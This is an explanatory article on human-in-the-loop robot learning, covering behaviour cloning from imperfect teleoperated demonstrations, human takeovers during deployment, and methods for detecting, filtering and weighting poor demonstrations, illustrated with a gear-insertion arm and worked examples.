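# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: learning from imperfect demonstrations and switching control between people and AI

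## The learning problem and the control problem

Human-in-the-loop machine learning is the study of systems in which people help train a machine, run it, or both. The learning problem is how a machine can learn a task from recordings of people who make mistakes and differ in skill. The control problem is how to decide who should act at each moment once the machine is at work, and when control should change hands.

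A robot arm in a small factory illustrates both problems. The arm has to pick up a gear and push it onto a shaft. Three operators teach it by teleoperation. Each operator moves a set of controls and the arm follows, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. One operator is quick and accurate, one is slower, and one is new and fumbles. The arm's software, called the agent, trains on all the demonstrations. The arm then starts work while one operator watches, ready to take over when a gear begins to slip.

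This arrangement is common. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation remains widely used because the recordings come from the robot that will do the work. It is also expensive, since every hour of data takes a robot and a person, and clumsy, since operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches. Potter believes that only a fraction of the data is useful for training. The work is also monotonous. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The second half of the story, with one person watching a working arm, closely follows an experiment in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), in which an arm inserted gears while an operator stood by to take over.

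### The task as a Markov decision process

Both problems rest on the same mathematical description of a task, the Markov decision process. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set it out as a tuple

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, H),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ the reward and $H$ the horizon. One attempt at the task, an episode, runs as follows. The world starts in some state, the agent draws an action from its policy, a reward arrives, $P$ determines the next state, and so on for at most $H$ steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. On a real robot this is a convenient fiction, because a gear can slip behind the gripper where no camera sees it.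 Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, a paper on training robots from their own experience, make the assumption openly and call it a common simplification.

The examples below use invented numbers, with a reward rule close to the one in that paper: the agent loses a point for every step until the gear is on the shaft, so a total of −60 means an attempt of about 60 steps. (Amin and colleagues add a large penalty for failure, which the examples leave out.)

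| Term | Meaning | Gear example |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | The situation at one step | Gripper open, 2 cm above the gear |
| Action $a$ | What the agent does in it | Lower the gripper by 5 mm |
| Policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ | The probability of each action in each state | Lower: 0.9; shift sideways: 0.1 |
| Reward $r$ | The score for one step | −1 until the gear is on the shaft |
| Horizon $H$ | The greatest number of steps in an episode | 200 |
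| Value function $V^\pi(s)$ | Expected total future reward from a state under a policy | −20: about 20 steps still to go |
| Advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ | How much better an action is than the policy's average from that state | Lowering: +1; shifting sideways: −9 |
| Regret | The gap between a reference policy's expected total and the learner's | Operators average −60, the arm −75: regret 15 |

In symbols, with $h$ for the current step,

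$$V^{\pi}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big], \qquad A^{\pi}_h(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) - V^{\pi}_h(s).$$

$Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the same expectation as $V^\pi_h(s)$, except that the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. In the example, lowering the gripper has $Q = -19$ and shifting it sideways has $Q = -29$. The policy lowers the gripper nine times in ten, which gives $0.9 \times (-19) + 0.1 \times (-29) = -20$, the value in the table.

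Regret is $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^\star$ is the reference policy. Foster and colleagues use the demonstrator as the reference and stress that the demonstrator need not perform well. Suppose the three operators average −40, −60 and −80 and record equally many episodes, so that the pool averages −60. An arm with zero regret against the pool still needs 20 more steps than the best operator, so low regret means little unless the reference is known.

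### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from the recordings is to treat them as a prediction exercise. For every recorded state, the agent predicts what the operator did next, and training adjusts the policy until the predictions fit. This is behaviour cloning. With $n$ recorded episodes, where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and action at step $h$ of episode $i$, the usual objective is the logarithmic loss, or log loss:

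$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the chosen model can represent, for instance all settings of a neural network's weights. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Minimising the sum is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Training a language model on human-written answers is also behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

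The formula contains no reward, so nobody has to assign a numerical value to a well-seated gear. But this also means that the loss contains no information about which recorded actions were good. Suppose the operators reached the earlier state, with the gripper above the gear, ten times. They lowered the gripper nine times, and the novice shifted it sideways once. The best-fitting clone lowers the gripper with probability 0.9, for a loss of about 3.25 over these ten steps, and so repeats the novice's mistake one time in ten. A policy that lowers it with probability 0.99 would do the job faster, but its loss is about 4.70, and a policy that never shifts sideways has an infinite loss.

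Even with clean recordings, no teacher can demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation a robot might meet, so the policy has to generalise (Chernova and Thomaz, *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, 2014). More demonstrations can help a lot. *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports a test in which a cheap arm had to pick out an object among distractors and put it in place. One imitation policy, ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. This result covers only one task and one arm. More demonstrations also may not stop errors from compounding, because a small slip can carry the arm into states that no operator recorded, where the policy's next prediction is worse.

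### Four ways to involve a person

So far, the operators have only recorded demonstrations beforehand, and the agent has trained on this fixed dataset without further help from them. Foster and colleagues call this offline imitation learning. It remains the dominant practice, largely because it takes little of the expert's time.

A person can also correct the agent during training. In the standard version, the partly trained agent drives the arm, and the operator supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reaches. The new data then cover the situations that the agent's mistakes produce. But the operator has to be available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues note can be costly or infeasible.

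After training, a person can decide some of the cases, which is called deferral. Suppose a camera checks each gear for cracks before the arm picks it up, and the software passes any doubtful picture to an inspector. Each decision is separate, because the inspector's answer on one gear does not change the picture of the next.

Taking control during operation is a different problem because a takeover changes what happens afterwards. An operator who grabs a slipping gear leaves the arm in a new position, from which the arm or the operator has to carry on. A gate decides when control passes to the person and when it passes back. It can be the operator's own judgement or a rule in the software. Liu and colleagues left the decision to the operator so that every task would end in success, but this meant the operator had to watch constantly. Each handover also causes delay and takes attention, which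 is a reason not to switch at every slight doubt.

### How takeovers and training feed each other

Much of the earlier work on shared control, as Liu and colleagues describe it, paired a person with a ready-made controller that never improved. Work on imitation, for its part, could treat the recordings as finished before the machine went into service. Separating the problems in this way makes each easier to study, but the arm in the factory does not respect the division. Liu and colleagues write the behaviour of the human-robot team as a single policy:

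$$\pi(a \mid s) = I_H(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + \big(1 - I_H(s)\big)\,\pi_R(a \mid s).$$

The person's policy is $\pi_H$ and the robot's is $\pi_R$. The gate $I_H(s)$ equals 1 in states where the person is in control and 0 elsewhere. The two goals are to raise the total reward that $\pi_R$ earns on its own and to lower $\mathbb{E}_\pi[I_H(s)]$, the expected share of steps that the person has to handle.

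In the formula, the two problems are linked because the states the team visits depend partly on $\pi_R$. A poor robot policy moves the arm into states it can't handle, which sets $I_H$ to 1 and keeps the operator busy. A better policy avoids those states. Each step with $I_H = 1$ also records what a person did in the kind of state where the robot was failing. The original demonstrations contain few such records, because competent operators seldom get into those states.

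Liu and colleagues ran this as a loop in a system called Sirius. They trained an initial policy on a small set of demonstrations and deployed it under supervision. While the robot arm worked, they trained the next policy on all the data so far, then replaced the old policy with it. Over three rounds, on two simulated and two real tasks, the robot's success rate without help rose and the operator's share of the steps fell. By the end, the arm worked alone most of the time on gear insertion. *ARMADA* (2025) reports a larger effect for a later system that detects its own failures. Its rate of human takeover fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, the later system had more room to improve because it started with a higher takeover rate, since it rewinds the arm after a failure and that takes extra human work.

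Both results support the link, though the takeover rate is hard to interpret because it depends on the operator as well as the robot. An operator who comes to trust the arm may step in less often, and a nervous one more often, even if the arm's performance has not changed. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task and acknowledge that this person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk could have biased the results. The team's success rate does not measure the robot's progress either, because the operator rescued every failing attempt in their experiments, which kept the rate at 100% throughout and would have done so with a much worse robot.

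Data from takeovers are also flawed. Amin and colleagues observe that stepping in is disruptive, that even expert operators cannot give corrections of consistent quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, goes further and assumes from the start that takeover recordings vary in quality. The factory that began with demonstrations from three unequal operators now collects corrections from whoever is on shift, so it must decide again in every round of training whose actions to trust.

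### From road following to general robot models

Neural networks were steering vehicles before most of these terms were in use. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a three-layer network that computed a steering direction from camera and laser range finder images. It was trained on simulated road images and then followed real roads, under certain conditions, in a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau later reported, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that the network could learn to drive a modified Chevrolet van on paved and unpaved roads in under five minutes from a human driver's reactions.

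In 2014, Chernova and Thomaz looked back on some thirty years of research under many names, including learning from demonstration and programming by demonstration. They saw attention to teachers who know the task but not the robot as a recent development, and warned that standard machine learning methods did not account for these teachers' limited patience and inconsistent input. Later research paid more attention to human takeovers. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) found that, for the same amount of human interaction, demonstrations followed by takeovers trained a better policy than demonstrations alone.

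Current systems combine these sources on a much larger scale. Amin and colleagues' model is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. It learned first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from its own attempts at particular tasks, with operators' corrections mixed in. On some of the hardest tasks, training on this experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the model's successor, for which they deliberately kept poor demonstrations, failed attempts and takeovers in the training data. They labelled episodes with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and at run time they set the requested quality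 to 5. Training still maximises an approximate form of the log-likelihood used in behaviour cloning, with the labels supplying the information about quality that this objective lacks.

The same company sells access to its models, and it reports that customers use them in a process similar to the factory loop. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes developers who train a model on their own recordings, watch where the robot fails, and then record more demonstrations of those situations. One of them, Almond, which makes two-armed robots, repeated this process for four days and ended up with a robot that files the burrs off spacers for its own assembly.

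## Finding out what is wrong with the demonstrations

Recording more demonstrations helps little if the new ones have the same faults. If a factory's robot arm keeps dropping gears, the factory first has to work out what kind of fault its recordings contain, because the remedy for one kind can make another worse.

### Five kinds of imperfection

| Kind | Gear example | What behaviour cloning learns | Trace in the data |
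|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A thumb twitches and the gripper jumps | To slip about as often as the operators did | The same person acts differently in the same state, scattering around one action |
| Shared bad habit | Most operators knock the gear against the shaft before pushing | The habit | Almost none, because everybody agrees |
| Unequal skill | The novice takes twice as long as the expert | A blend of their behaviour | Length, pauses and corrections vary by operator |
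| Several valid ways | Half go left around a post, half go right | Both routes or a useless average, depending on the policy | Actions form clusters, and each cluster succeeds |
| Hidden information | The operator sees a mark that the camera misses | A guess | Actions split in states that look identical to the agent |

Recordings are harder to learn from when operators take different routes or can see more than the camera, even though neither is an operator mistake.

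*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) models a recorded action as $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $a^*$ is the action the person meant to show and $\epsilon$ is an error whose distribution can differ from state to state. Averaging over many recordings roughly cancels random slips, but it does not remove errors from a shared habit, because those are all in the same direction.

Hidden information sets a limit that extra data cannot lift. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, give the example of an operator who looks straight at an object while something blocks the robot's camera. If $Z$ is what only the operator knows, then

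$$H(A \mid S) \ge I(A; Z \mid S).$$

The left side is the entropy of the action given the state, or how uncertain the action remains once the agent has seen the state. The right side is how much $Z$ would reveal about the action. Suppose the operator turns the gear left or right according to a mark on its underside, and each direction is equally likely. The mark gives one bit of information about the action, so an agent that cannot see it can do no better than guess at random.

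### What copying does with each kind

If a task requires ten correct decisions, and demonstrators make each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they succeed with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$. A policy that copies their action frequencies has the same success rate. But given enough recordings, a policy that always takes the most common action at each decision gets all ten right.

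If 60% of the demonstrators share a bad habit at one of the ten decisions, the success rate of the policy that copies frequencies falls to $0.8^9 \times 0.4$, about 5%. The policy that takes the most common action selects the habit every time and never succeeds. Sagheb and Losey object that an earlier method, which concentrates on the most frequent behaviour, fails in this way when most of the dataset is not expert.

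Averaging goes wrong in another way. Suppose a post stands between the arm and the gear, and half the operators steer 30° to the left of it and half 30° to the right. A policy that outputs a single angle $x$ and trains on squared error has an expected loss of

$$\tfrac12 (x-30)^2 + \tfrac12 (x+30)^2 = x^2 + 900,$$

which is lowest at $x = 0$. The arm drives straight into the post, although no operator ever did. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, prove the general version:

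$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s) - a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(s) - \mu(s)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Var}[a \mid s],$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the average recorded action in state $s$. Training can only pull the policy towards that average. The variance, 900 in the example, stays whatever the policy does.

A policy that can give probability to several separate angles avoids the collision, since log loss is lowest when it puts half on each route. If it has no memory, it might still sample left at one step and right at the next. Where the split comes from hidden information, the arm still picks a side at random and is wrong half the time.

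### Two models of imperfect people

To reason backwards from recordings to what people meant, one needs a model of how they err. Under noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the better action. In the earlier gear example, lowering the gripper had $Q = -19$ and shifting it sideways had $Q = -29$, and the operators lowered it nine times in ten. That fits $\beta = \ln 9 / 10 \approx 0.22$. With this $\beta$, the same operators would take the worse of two actions about 45% of the time if the values differed by one step, and about 1% of the time if they differed by 20. So the model predicts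 many small mistakes and few large ones, which is reasonable for slips.

The formula handles habits badly. If 60% of people knock the gear against the shaft out of habit and 40% push it straight on, the formula can fit those percentages with a positive $\beta$ only if knocking has the higher value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that people depart from rationality systematically and that repeated poor actions distort inference under this model.

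The other model treats each person as a mixture of good and poor behaviour:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi_{\text{good}}(a \mid s) + (1-\rho_i)\,\pi_{\text{poor}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s expertise level. If good behaviour always lowers the gripper and poor behaviour lowers it half the time, a novice with $\rho = 0.6$ lowers it 80% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues use a coarser version, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the demonstrations is clean and the rest is noisy around the same average action. The variance that no policy can remove is then $\alpha\sigma_c^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of the clean and noisy demonstrations. If two thirds of the data is clean, with $\sigma_c^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 16$, the total is 6, and the noisy third contributes about 5.3 of it.

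The mixture can represent consistently poor behaviour, but the recordings alone don't show which component is the good one. If we swap the labels "good" and "poor" and replace every $\rho_i$ by $1 - \rho_i$, the predicted actions stay the same.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour. The argument assumes that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so recording the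 operator for longer would not help.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Consider four accounts of an operator who usually seats the gear and sometimes fumbles:

- The operator wants the gear on the shaft and makes mistakes.
- The operator wants nothing and simply moves this way.
- The operator wants exactly these movements, fumbles included, and performs them perfectly.
- The operator wants the gear off the shaft and is extraordinarily bad at it.

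Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Saying that the person wants nothing, or wants exactly these movements, adds almost nothing to that minimum. The reversed goal is the sensible explanation with two minus signs, so it has about the same length. The sensible explanation also has to specify how and when the person errs, which probably makes it longer than the empty ones. The argument for this last claim is qualitative, and the formal results require a "reasonable" programming language, a condition they leave partly to intuition. Still, the proof about the reversed goal is enough by itself to rule out simplicity as a guide. An agent that guesses the wrong goal can do serious damage, because whatever policy it follows, some goal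 compatible with the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

Choosing between explanations that fit the recordings equally well requires a normative assumption, meaning a belief from outside the recordings about which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. In a factory, this can be easy to supply. A sensor that confirms the gear is on the shaft rules out the reversed goal and identifies the failed attempts. Somebody who knows the job still has to judge whether knocking the gear against the shaft is a bad habit or a deliberate check for burrs. Ratings, comparisons between recordings and a small set of trusted demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Methods that need no labels also make assumptions, usually that good behaviour is common, consistent or smooth.

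### Six operators in robomimic

Much of the recent work tests those assumptions on robomimic, a benchmark from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people steered a simulated robot with smartphones, and the researchers grouped them in pairs as better, okay and worse. Each person recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In the Can task the arm moves a drinks can to another bin, and in Square it fits a square nut over a rod. The table gives the average length of each pair's demonstrations and the success rate of policies trained on them, with and without a memory of recent steps.

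| Operators | Can: steps | Can: no memory | Can: memory | Square: steps | Square: no memory | Square: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 143 | 83% | 99% | 185 | 59% | 66% |
| Okay | 181 | 72% | 95% | 265 | 27% | 45% |
| Worse | 304 | 57% | 92% | 357 | 22% | 39% |

Demonstration length tracks skill closely here and is easy to measure. The worse pair's demonstrations were longer, so they made up 48% of the recorded steps for Can but only a third of the demonstrations. A loss that counts every step equally therefore gives the slowest people the most influence.

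Poor demonstrations were not always harmful, though. Adding the worse pair's Square recordings to the better pair's lowered success from 59% to 47% for models without memory, but raised it from 66% to 73% for models with memory. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, attribute such gains to the wider range of states that inefficient demonstrations pass through. However, the added recordings also doubled the amount of data, and 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator led to a higher success rate of 84%.

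The benchmark also shows signs of the other faults. Giving the policy memory raised success from 17% to 71% on a long two-arm task, even when only proficient operators had recorded the demonstrations. One plausible reason is that people act on what happened earlier in the episode, which is hidden from a policy that sees only the present. On the version of that task recorded by the mixed operators, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced an output that could represent several distinct actions with one that could not, and success fell by 58% in relative terms.

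### Detecting bad demonstrations automatically

The robomimic operators finished their tasks, but when Sojib and Begum recruited 15 people who had never worked with robots, many of the demonstrations went wrong. Some people struggled with the controls before succeeding, and others failed. The researchers then replaced 20% of a good dataset with such recordings. Struggling demonstrations reduced success at closing a real drawer from 100% to 20%, and in the Square task from 57% to 25%.

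The detector BED trains a policy while learning a weight for each demonstration. The weights multiply each demonstration's prediction error and must add up to the number of demonstrations presumed correct. Training therefore moves weight away from demonstrations that the policy cannot predict from the others. A further term penalises unusual paths. Over five tasks, BED wrongly accepted 8 of 104 struggling demonstrations and 15 of 104 failed ones. It also accepted 27 of 104 deliberate failures, such as efficiently throwing a can out of the bin, in which the movements were skilled and resembled the correct ones.

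Sojib and Begum state that they assume correct demonstrations outnumber bad ones and agree with each other more. A bad habit shared by 60% of operators would violate both assumptions. The test also favoured their detector, BED, because one expert, the first author, had recorded all the good demonstrations on four of the five tasks. BED may have detected some demonstrations as bad because a different person's style set them apart.

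Hejna and colleagues measure agreement more directly. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information between states and actions,

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S),$$

which is high when actions vary overall but are predictable from the state. Suppose the gripper is empty in half the states and holds a gear in the other half. An operator who always lowers it when empty and lifts it when full scores $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. One who slips one time in ten scores about 0.53, and one who tosses a coin scores 0. So does one who always lowers it, because then nothing varies. DemInf compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers, estimates each step's contribution from its nearest neighbours, and averages over the demonstration. The averaging is necessary because even good operators become unpredictable at the moment of grasping, and a filter on single steps would throw those moments away.

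DemInf sorted demonstrations largely as expert raters did. But its score drops whether the demonstrator makes a mistake, takes a different route or uses information hidden from the learner, and it stays high when demonstrators share a bad habit.

Smoothness can be measured from a single recording. Kulkarni and colleagues start from research on human movement, in which skilled motion is smooth. One of their measures is how quickly the frequency spectrum of the arm's speed dies away. The other fits a simple curve to each stretch between gripper contacts and measures how far the real path strays from it. Even among 100 demonstrations of the Square task labeled "better" in robomimic, a policy trained on the smoothest 50 by the curve measure succeeded 82% of the time, against 47% for one trained on the other 50. Smoothness also depends on the device. Guiding the arm by hand gave smoother recordings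 than virtual-reality controllers, which gave smoother ones than a desktop 3D mouse. A poor score may therefore reflect the device rather than the person's skill, and a smooth demonstration can still be poor in other ways.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposes a faster score, the total spectral power of the gripper's position. It ranked a dataset in about ten seconds, while DemInf took five hours. In a test where five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave, keeping only the best-scoring 60% of each person's recordings raised average success from 15% to 38%, with 20 attempts per policy. The paper's explanation is that shaky movement adds power at high frequencies. But its formula adds up the power at all frequencies, and by Parseval's theorem that total depends only on the recording's length and the gripper's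 distance from the origin. A perfectly smooth demonstration at half speed would score about four times worse. The score may therefore work largely because unskilled people are slow. The paper compares it with path length and jerkiness, but not with duration.

All these scores can be applied to whole demonstrations, but a bad demonstration may contain good parts. *SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores short segments by how well a few coordinated patterns account for all the movement in them. A motionless arm would score perfectly, so the method adds a term for variation. It uses the scores as rewards in training.

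*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) questions whether demonstrations should be judged by their apparent quality. Its method runs a trained policy, marks each attempt as a success or failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those attempts. In one test, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one third lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. DemInf had scored the lifting demonstrations lower because they varied more. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the rebalanced data succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. On robomimic, too, data that people rated lower sometimes produced the better policy.

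CUPID needs a trained policy and, on a real robot, about 25 attempts. It was also unreliable when Sojib and colleagues tested it. Policies trained on the half of the data that CUPID selected averaged 53% success, compared with 58% for policies trained on all the data.

### An order for the inspection

The order below puts cheap checks first and leaves automatic scores until someone has settled what "good" means.

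1. Define success, including any damage or time limit that matters, and label the outcome of every demonstration. No motion score can supply this.
2. Record the operator, device and session for each demonstration, then compare lengths and failure rates between operators on similar starting positions. Large gaps suggest unequal skill.
3. Watch the longest demonstrations and a random sample from each operator. Note where people pause, retry or take different routes.
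4. Find states where the actions split, and show someone only the images and readings that the agent receives. If they cannot tell which action is right, look for hidden information and add a sensor or memory. If both actions work, label them as separate strategies and keep both.
5. Examine the decisions on which everybody agrees. Ask an experienced worker why people act that way, and record a few attempts done differently. If these do better, the agreement was a shared habit.
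6. Score predictability or smoothness within each operator, device and strategy, and watch the ten best and ten worst recordings to see what the score has picked up.
7. Train one policy on the top-scoring half, one on the bottom half and one on a random half, and run each on the robot under the conditions it will face. If the top half does not win clearly, do not use the score to discard data.

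## Filtering, weighting and partly using mixed-quality demonstrations

A factory that knows some of its demonstrations are poor can discard the poor ones, give them less weight, estimate what the operator meant to do, or learn only certain features from them. None of these options requires a reward signal, but each needs some other information, such as labels, a small set of clean demonstrations, or a record of who made each demonstration.

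Many of the methods change one thing in the behaviour-cloning loss, which is how much each recorded action counts. If action $j$ has the weight $w_j$, training looks for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{j} w_j \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}.$$

Ordinary behaviour cloning sets every weight to 1, and filtering sets some to 0. Sagheb and Losey show that several published methods fit this form and differ only in how they set the weights. In the earlier gear example, with nine good steps and one sideways step by the novice, a weight of 0.2 on the sideways step cuts its probability from 10% to 0.2/9.2, or about 2%. But a weight matters only relative to the weights on other actions in similar states. If only the novice reached a state, a low weight on everything the novice did there changes little.

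| Choice | What it needs besides the recordings | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discard poor demonstrations | A quality score and a cut-off | Loses states and skills that only the discarded data contain |
| Weight by confidence | A person's scores for part of the data | Repeats the scorer's misjudgements |
| Weight by discriminator | A small clean set | Marks down good behaviour that the clean set lacks |
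| Weight by expertise | The demonstrator's identity for every recording | Breaks down when everyone is equally skilled, or when people differ more in style than in quality |
| Infer the intended action | An estimate of how large the errors are | Oversimplifies the task if the estimate is too large, and leaves shared habits in place |
| Learn only some features | A split into good and poor data | Copies the faults too if the wrong features get through |

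### Confidence scores for part of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, start from the observation that judging takes less skill than performing. Basketball fans, in their example, could score play that they could never produce themselves. A scorer gives a state-action pair $x$ a confidence $r(x)$, the probability that it came from good behaviour. If $\alpha$ is the share of good data in the whole set, Bayes' rule gives

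$$p_{\text{good}}(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\, p(x).$$

Weighting each pair by $r(x)/\alpha$ therefore makes the mixed dataset resemble a purely good one. If a third of the data is good ($\alpha = 1/3$), a pair with a confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with a confidence of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3.

Scoring everything would take too long, so Wu and colleagues developed two algorithms that need scores for only part of the data. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator network learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the recorded ones. The agent earns reward for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded. The recordings stay fixed, but the agent has to practise, and a real robot arm would drop many gears while doing so.

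The algorithm 2IWIL trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs together, predicts the missing scores, and then runs GAIL on the weighted data. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the policy. IC-GAIL skips the prediction and instead mixes the agent's behaviour with poor behaviour, in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, training the agent until this mixture matches the whole dataset. Since the mixture and the dataset contain the same poor part, the agent's part must then match the good part of the dataset. The scored pairs, weighted by $1-r$, stand in for the poor behaviour. When good data are scarce, the agent makes up only a small part of the mixture and learns slowly.

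Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated walking and running robots. They took equal amounts of data from a fully trained policy and two half-trained ones, and scored 20% of it. Both algorithms did far better than GAIL trained on the whole mixture without scores. IC-GAIL was the slower of the two but came close to the fully trained policy on four tasks. However, the scores came from a classifier, not people. Random noise in the scores did little harm, but random errors average out, whereas a person who thinks a deliberate check for burrs is a bad habit will score it too low every time. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023), which later compared its own method with both algorithms, had no human scores either. It used each demonstrator's normalised reward instead, which is impossible in a factory without a reward signal.

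An algorithm can also learn the confidence scores during training. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) uses an inner loss to train the policy on weighted demonstrations and an outer loss to evaluate the resulting policy and adjust the weights. People don't have to score individual actions, but they do have to supply an outer loss that measures how good the policy is.

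### A small clean set and a discriminator

A discriminator can also weight recorded actions without the agent having to practice. It learns to distinguish a small trusted set of recordings from the rest, and each action then counts according to how closely it resembles the trusted ones.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Dexora*, used this approach for a robot with two arms and two twelve-jointed hands. From 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations they selected those among the smoothest 20% by both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This left about 18%. They then replayed the recorded commands on the robot, and about 15% of the original demonstrations finished the task without a collision. With these as the clean set, the discriminator $d$ minimises

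$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[-\log(1-d)].$$

The loss treats every demonstration outside the clean set as a negative example, including good ones that just missed the cut. It is lowest when

$$d = \frac{\tfrac12\, p_{\text{clean}}}{\tfrac12\, p_{\text{clean}} + p_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A movement that is equally common in both sets then scores 1/3, and one that is four times as common in the clean set scores 2/3. A movement missing from the clean set scores 0, which Zhang and colleagues raise to 0.1. A valid but unusual route therefore scores only 0.1 if no clean demonstration includes it. Because smoothness helped to define the clean set, the discriminator will probably favour smooth movement even when smoothness doesn't help with the task.

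In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to any method that reduces a demonstration to a number. A weight of 0.2, for example, doesn't show whether the arm approached the wrong gear or pushed the right one at a bad angle. They use task-specific rules to turn each state and action into a short text about progress, the quality of the action and how the movement should change. A language model learns to predict these texts. Training then penalizes the policy when its action makes the text for the expert's action less likely. This did better than discriminator weighting on eight simulated tasks, but it takes more human input. It needs a set of expert demonstrations and somebody to write down what a desirable action looks like in each task.

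### Weighting by the demonstrator's expertise

If the factory has logged who made each recording, differences between operators can take the place of labels. ILEED, the method of *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), models demonstrator $i$ as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi_{\text{good}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\rho_i(s)\big)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

This is the mixture of good and poor behaviour from the previous section, with the poor part fixed as a random choice among all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. The expertise level $\rho_i$ can vary by state, so the model can represent an operator who picks up gears well but seats them badly. ILEED finds the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable.

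Assuming that the poor part is random means treating the more consistent part as the good one. This works for slips, but if an operator always knocks the gear against the shaft, the model would learn that habit as expert behavior. ILEED also requires knowing who gave each demonstration. When Sagheb and Losey ran a version without identities on pooled recordings of 20 people, the robot arm barely moved.

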